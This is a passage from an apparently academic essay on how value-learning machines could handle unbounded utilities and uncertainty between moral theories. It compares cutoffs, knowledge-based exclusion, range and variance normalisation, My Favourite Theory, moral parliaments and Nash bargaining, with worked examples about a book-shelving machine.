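In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is approaching and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although firing all the systems would almost certainly work. Operators could consider what the whole group can achieve, but then what each ought to do depends on how many other systems exist, including ones too far away to influence. Many copies of the same value learner would face the same problem.

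### Ignoring what one knows to be false

Another approach excludes hypotheses that one knows to be false, instead of those with low probability. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, states the rule as conditioning on what one knows and then maximising expected utility. Under this knowledge-first decision theory, someone may give the mugger's story a positive probability but still know that it is false, and so leave it out of the calculation.

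Baker argues that this does not carry over to moral theories. Outlandish factual claims usually explain the evidence worse than ordinary ones do, but a moral theory's amplifications don't have that weakness. Baker gives two further examples of high-stakes views that we don't know to be false: absolutism about acts such as murder, and longtermism, on which many present choices have enormous stakes because they affect countless future people. A value learner that excluded such views as known falsehoods would assume knowledge that moral philosophers don't have.

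The rule also allows a money pump. In Kosonen's example, ticket A pays a great prize if all seven of your lottery numbers are right, and ticket B pays a modest prize if at least five are. Suppose you know that A will lose but don't know that B will. You hold B, and if five numbers turn out right, someone will offer you A in exchange. By then you will no longer know that A will lose, so you will accept. But now you consider A worthless, so you would pay to prevent the exchange.

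Kosonen notes that the problem might be avoided if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. You could not then know that A will lose while being unsure whether you might lose that knowledge. For a machine, the more basic difficulty is that somebody has to define knowledge in a form it can use. If they define it as a high enough probability, the rule becomes a probability threshold again, with the same problem of counting hypotheses.

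### Beliefs about finitely many outcomes

If a machine's beliefs cover only finitely many outcomes at a time, it can't believe that it faces a St Petersburg or Pasadena game, and the lottery that was better than itself can't arise. Expected utility theory is also better supported in the finite case. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson restricts the theory to lotteries with finitely many outcomes and finds compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

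A defender of cutoffs can add that no brain or computer considers infinitely many possibilities anyway. But leaving out outcomes can be riskier than rounding distances to finitely many values, as computers do. Rounding does little harm because it barely changes a distance, whereas an omitted outcome may be worth vastly more or less than any the machine keeps.

It is also unclear which outcomes to include, since one can always list another way the universe could be. In a note to *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano asks in what sense the other outcomes exist if every decision involves only finitely many. Perhaps a person could face infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. But then the person's parents, whose choices affected how their child would act in all those decisions, seem to have faced infinitely many outcomes at once.

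The paradox returns in another form when the machine refines its beliefs. Suppose it builds a belief about the St Petersburg game by adding one possible result at a time, and assigns the leftover probability to a payoff of zero. The *n*th belief and the next differ only in where they put a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so successive beliefs soon become almost identical, but their expected values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

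In other games, the values move back and forth. If the payoffs are −4, 16, −64, 256 and so on, with the same probabilities, the successive values are −2, 2, −6, 10 and −22, and each swing is twice as large as the last. For the Pasadena game, the limit depends on the order in which the machine adds results.

One could treat the whole sequence of refinements as the machine's state of belief, so that two sequences approaching the same probabilities could have different values. The machine would then need a reason to refine in one order rather than another. It would also need a way to combine sequences when it is unsure which applies, as a value learner always is.

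Beliefs that cover only finitely many outcomes also make learning harder. Updating by Bayes' rule can't give probability to an outcome that the machine has left out, so the machine needs a separate procedure for adding outcomes, and the value of its actions may jump whenever it uses that procedure.

### Learners that sample or store hypotheses

A real program considers only finitely many histories and hypotheses, so it always returns a number if their values are finite. Suppose a machine estimates the value of the St Petersburg game by drawing results at random and averaging them. The average tends to grow with the number of draws, from roughly 10 for a thousand to roughly 20 for a million. If the alternative is a sure payoff of 15, a machine with time for a million draws will probably play and one with time for only a thousand probably won't, even if they have the same beliefs and values.

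The average also depends on luck. A million draws have about an 11% chance of including a payoff of 2²⁴ or more, and one such payoff adds about 17 or more to the average.

If a machine stores only its most probable hypotheses, its threshold falls as its memory grows. In the example with T and R, if the machine stores amplifications in pairs of equal size, action A's lead over B grows by 0.1 with every pair. Adding memory would therefore make the machine willing to give up more for A.

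Designers can look for this by repeating the calculation with new samples and longer lists, and can distrust any ranking that changes. They can also evaluate both actions on the same sample, which removes the noise from hypotheses under which the actions do equally well in every case. But a stable answer doesn't prove that the expectation exists. In the Pasadena game with 1% larger gains, for example, the total grows too slowly for any computer to detect.

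## Rescaling the hypotheses, or not averaging them

A cutoff leaves the surviving hypotheses on their original scales, so one just above the threshold can still determine the machine's choice by itself. Normalisation rescales each utility hypothesis so that all of them have the same spread by some statistical measure, then takes the average. Designers who distrust any common scale can avoid averaging, for example by having the machine act on the most probable hypothesis.

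### Range and variance

Range normalisation, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories, gives each hypothesis's worst option a value of 0 and its best option a value of 1:

U′(x) = (U(x) − min U) / (max U − min U)

Variance normalisation gives each hypothesis a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

U′(x) = (U(x) − mean of U) / (standard deviation of U)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If all options are equally good under a hypothesis, the spread is zero and can't be divided by. Both methods leave that hypothesis unscaled because it can't affect the choice.

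Suppose the book-shelving machine can arrange the books by author, subject or colour. It assigns 60% probability to a modest hypothesis and 40% to a grand one, whose values run into the millions.

| | Author | Subject | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest hypothesis | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Grand hypothesis | 0 | 4,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Average without rescaling | 6 | 1,600,005 | 4,000,000 |
| Average after range normalisation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
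| Average after variance normalisation | 0.04 | 0.29 | −0.33 |

Without rescaling, the grand hypothesis determines the choice, and the machine shelves by colour. With either normalisation, it shelves by subject, which is nearly the best option under the modest hypothesis and a middling one under the grand hypothesis.

Dividing a hypothesis's values by its range *r* has the same effect on the choice as dividing its weight *w* by *r*, since w × (U/r) = (w/r) × U. Here the weights become 0.6/10 and 0.4/10,000,000, so the grand hypothesis counts as if its credence were about one in 1.5 million. This resembles a leverage penalty, but the machine still assigns the grand hypothesis a credence of 0.4 when it makes predictions or learns. Normalisation also magnifies small stakes, which a leverage penalty hardly changes, so a hypothesis whose values never differ by more than a thousandth ends up with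 the same range as all the others.

### Equal say

Range normalisation can give a crude theory far too much influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) describes someone who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The absolutist theory puts nearly all options into two classes, permitted and forbidden, so one lie spans almost its whole range. After range normalisation, the lie weighs as much as condemning ten billion people to agony, so she should tell the murderer the truth even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

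Variance normalisation reduces the absolutist theory's influence because the theory's values form two clusters, which gives it a large standard deviation for its range. Under the utilitarian theory, most options lie close together and only a few are extreme, so the standard deviation is smaller relative to the range.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge such methods by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They make this precise in two ways. The first treats a theory as a point in a space with one axis for each option. A theory that values all options equally lies on the diagonal and has no influence, so distance from the diagonal can serve as a measure of influence. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so equal say means equal variance. Other distance measures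 support other methods. For example, range normalisation follows if only the largest difference along any axis counts. The three authors prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but concede that it isn't obviously the right choice.

The other argument assumes we don't know how credence is divided among the theories. It measures a theory's influence by how much a small increase in its credence improves decisions by that theory's own standard. The chance that the increase changes a choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the values the theory assigns them, and the gain from changing the choice equals that difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the squared difference, which averages twice the variance across pairs of options. So theories have equal influence in this sense only if their variances are equal.

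Both arguments compare ways of normalising, but neither shows that anyone should normalise. As MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge, theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and if little is at stake under a theory, we should presumably represent it as having low stakes.

### What happens to the divergence

Normalisation removes the divergence that amplifications cause. T, 2T and 4T become one function, and the amplifications of R become another. If T's family has 99% of the credence, action A leads action B by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 after range normalisation, regardless of the order in which we add the terms. If T's family has 51%, A leads by 0.02, whereas matching outcomes by rank made the lead infinite.

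The average also exists for any other collection of hypotheses that we can normalise by range, because every value then lies between 0 and 1. Variance normalisation limits each option's value separately, but sets no limit common to all options. If an option makes up a fraction *m* of all the options, *m* times its squared distance from the mean can't exceed the variance. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the option's value lies between −1/√m and 1/√m under every hypothesis.

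This protection fails for a hypothesis that has no finite spread. If the machine normalises the expected values of its actions, those values have to exist. The Pasadena hypothesis doesn't provide any, so it has no maximum, minimum or variance over the actions. If the machine normalises the values of histories, every unbounded hypothesis has an infinite range, but its variance may still be finite, given a probability measure over the histories. For example, a hypothesis that assigns utility 2*n* when a coin first lands heads on toss *n* has a standard deviation of about 2.8. MacAskill and colleagues say an advantage of variance voting, their name for averaging after variance normalisation, is that it can handle many unbounded theories. But a finite variance requires a finite mean, so if the machine uses the same measure to compute expectations, variance normalisation can't help with any hypothesis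 whose expectation is infinite or undefined. Dividing by an infinite spread would turn all its values into zeros, effectively deleting it.

The equal-say arguments also have limits. The argument from distance covers only decisions with finitely many options, and it gives each option the same weight. The argument from added credence needs an assumption that keeps a theory's influence finite. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that without this assumption, the influence can be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

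Normalising expected values can make learning perverse, though it may look safer than normalising histories because a machine with finitely many actions needs only finitely many numbers from each hypothesis. An example from Christian Tarsney in MacAskill and colleagues' book shows the problem. Theory X has a credence of 4/9 and theory Y has 5/9, but Y's values depend on an unknown fact.

| | Credence | Option A | Option B | Option C |
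|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory X | 4/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory Y, if the fact holds | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory Y, if it doesn't | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Y's expected values are 8, 10 and 12. Normalisation scales up this mild preference for C until it is as strong as X's preference for A, and the agent chooses C because Y has more credence. If evidence then rules out the middle row, under which A was best, X's credence rises to 4/7 and the agent switches to A, even though it has lost a reason to choose A.

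MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively favour taking a single expectation over both facts and moral theories. A value learner that did this would normalise the values of histories before taking any average, so unbounded hypotheses would again have an infinite range.

They also normalise a theory individually only if it shares no scale with any other. Theories that do share a scale are normalised as a group, which preserves their relative sizes. On their view T and its amplifications share a scale, so the amplifications would keep their relative sizes, and the group might have infinite variance.

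### Real differences in stakes

Baker objects that giving theories equal influence makes an agent ignore how much is at stake. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between the demanding morality of Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" and Dudeism, a self-styled religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling, but normalisation gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view.

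The objection is strongest against narrow normalisation, which rescales theories for each decision using only the options available in it. Broad normalisation fixes the scales once, across all the decisions the agent might face, so a choice about whether to lie can matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kant's ethics. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad version partly for this reason. Broad normalisation answers part of Baker's objection, since it lets one theory have more influence over a particular decision. But it can't represent a theory like Dudeism, under which less seems to be at stake in *every* decision.

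Narrow normalisation also produces cycles. With only two options, it reduces each theory to a vote for one of them. Suppose three theories with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rank the options C-B-A, A-C-B and B-A-C, from best to worst. The agent then chooses B over A and C over B, each with 70% of the credence behind it, and A over C with 60%. Broad normalisation avoids this but requires the agent to know roughly where an option lies among all possible options. Partly for that reason, MacAskill and colleagues favour narrow normalisation in their book, though they say they are not confident.

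Another reply to Baker is that some theories have no common scale, so there is no real difference in their stakes to ignore. This reply has some force for a machine that learned its hypotheses only from people's choices, because choices don't reveal a common unit. It doesn't apply if the hypotheses already share a unit, such as the number of books saved from a burst pipe.

### Strategies and irrelevant options

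AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents work done with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, considers an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. One example is exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. An agent with even a tiny credence in this theory would create as many people as it could.

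Armstrong defines utilities over the agent's deterministic policies, which are complete plans for what to do after every possible observation. Each hypothesis gives each policy an expected utility, and the agent normalises those numbers. The agent controls nothing but its policy, so an outcome with enormous utility affects the scale only as far as some policy makes it likely. A finite set of policies also has a best and a worst member, provided that every policy has a finite expected utility. But no policy has a finite expected utility if the utility function is computable and unbounded and the prior is of the kind de Blanc studied.

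Besides range, variance and the average difference between policies, Armstrong considers the gap between the best policy and the average one. Armstrong finds this max-mean method most appealing because an agent's job is to do better than a random policy would. But it treats mirror-image theories differently. If nine options are worth 0 and one is worth −10, the best option exceeds the mean by 1. If that one is worth +10 instead, the gap is 9. After rescaling, the theory with one terrible option would therefore have nine times the influence of the theory with one wonderful option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the method for this kind of asymmetry.

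Armstrong finds that range normalisation, which sounds the crudest, has the best formal properties. Adding a duplicate of an existing policy doesn't change the range, but it generally changes the variance. A measure over options can fix this by dividing an option's share between its copies, but irrelevant observations can also change the variance. Suppose one hypothesis concerns only what the machine does on days when its owner is at home, and on those days the machine first sees whether the sky is grey or blue. Its policies can now depend on the colour, although the colour doesn't affect utility under any hypothesis. If both colours are equally likely and we weight all policies equally, a policy's value under this hypothesis becomes the average of two independent choices, which halves the variance. Variance normalisation then gives the hypothesis about 41% more influence, even though the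 range hasn't changed.

Every method still depends on which options are available. Suppose the book-shelving machine could also leave the books out in the rain, which is worth −90 under the modest hypothesis and 0 under the grand one. The modest hypothesis now has a range of 100, so range normalisation shrinks the differences in value it assigns to the three arrangements to a tenth of their former size. Colour then scores 0.94 and subject 0.75, and the machine switches to shelving by colour because of an option it would never take. Variance normalisation gives the same reversal. According to Armstrong, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can avoid this dependence unless one hypothesis determines every choice.

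A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested making one dollar worth the same under every theory, so that remote possibilities wouldn't determine how the theories are scaled. The same reader then noticed a problem when value under some theory is the logarithm of the money spent on it. The less the agent spends on that theory, the more an extra dollar is worth under it, so the rule scales the theory down further and the agent spends even less, until it spends nothing. The reader still thought the idea was sensible for value learning, but not for moral uncertainty.

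### Acting on the most probable hypothesis

The simplest rule that avoids averaging is to follow the hypothesis with the highest credence, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. A Pasadena hypothesis with a credence of one in a million then has no effect. The rule stays defined as long as one hypothesis is more probable than every other and gives every action a finite expected value. If the favourite has an undefined expectation, the machine can't use the rule to choose an action.

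Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe two faults in the rule. It ignores stakes, so if an option is slightly better under a theory with 51% credence and disastrous under one with 49%, the rule still chooses it. Like credence thresholds, the rule also depends on how finely we divide the theories.

Worse, a value learner that acts only on its most probable hypothesis may have no reason to ask what its owner wants. In the original example, the most probable hypothesis is that the owner wants the books arranged by author. If the machine assumes this is right, shelving at once is worth 1 and asking first is worth only 0.82, so it never asks.

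### A moral parliament

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) describes a suggestion by Nick Bostrom and others that an uncertain agent should imagine a parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain over what to do.

Whether this rule stays defined depends on how the delegates decide. If they only vote on rankings, the size of the stakes doesn't matter, and an unbounded hypothesis causes no trouble as long as it ranks the actions. If it ranks none of them, as when every expectation is undefined, its delegates could abstain. But if the delegates bargain, they need some measure of how much each theory would gain from a deal, which again requires finite expected values.

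Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each theory's representative receives a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representative of an extreme hypothesis with a credence of one in a million would initially control a millionth of the budget, however large the hypothesis's stakes. This works for money or time, which the agent can divide. It gives less guidance when the machine must put one collection of books in a single order.

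### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard solution from bargaining theory, named after the mathematician John Nash. The agent chooses the option *a* that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

where pᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, uᵢ(a) is the option's expected utility under that theory, and dᵢ is the utility of the disagreement point, which represents a failure to agree. Only options at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory are eligible.

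Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a constant multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so amplifying a theory doesn't change which option is chosen. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence. In the example with the modest and grand hypotheses, suppose the disagreement point is 0 under both. Shelving by author and shelving by colour then both score zero, because each is worth nothing under one of the hypotheses, so the machine shelves by subject.

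The model requires the available options to have bounded utilities under every theory. A hypothesis that is unbounded over outcomes can meet this condition if the machine has finitely many actions and each has a finite expected utility. A Pasadena hypothesis can't meet it, and even a tiny credence in one leaves a factor of the product undefined. The designers would have to remove that hypothesis before using the model.

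The result of bargaining also depends on how the agent groups its decisions. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, under which the donation decision matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing decision matters far more. Under bargaining, she should toss a coin for each decision if she treats them separately, but if she treats them together, she should refrain from killing and donate to prevent extinction, which is nearly the best combination under both theories. A value learner that handled its tasks one at a time would miss such compromises.

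Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash approach somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but "not completely immune", because the result depends on the disagreement point. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0 under theory 1, which has 99% of the credence, and 0 and 1 under theory 2, which has 1%. If the disagreement point is worth −1,000 under theory 1 and −1 under theory 2, the Nash solution is the option that theory 2 ranks higher. Choosing that option reduces theory 1's gain over the disagreement point by only about a thousandth, which is too small a loss to change the result even with 99% credence in theory 1.

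This result doesn't depend on the size of theory 2's stakes, since multiplying all its utilities by a billion would not change it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that any way of choosing the disagreement point is uniquely compelling, and are unsure whether realistic cases meet the condition for a fanatical result. They also leave open whether fanaticism is a fault. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, and think resistance to fanaticism is the most plausible reason to disagree.
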